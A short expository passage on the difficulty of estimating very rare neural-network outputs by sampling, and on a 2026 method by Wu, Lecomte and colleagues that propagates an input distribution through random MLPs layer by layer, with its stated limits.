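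The true values in this benchmark are also uncertain. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion runs produce the output about four times, which gives a relative error of 48%. An estimate at that level could be wrong by a factor of two, and the comparison would not be enough to detect it.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with a mathematical description of the input distribution and approximate how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. For the same amount of computing, this was in some cases over 100 times more accurate than sampling, and the advantage grew as the events became rarer. So far, they have shown this mainly for networks with random, untrained weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. The method also needs a formal description of the inputs, which developers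 can write for a board game or a simulated physical system but not for the images a camera will take of real runways.
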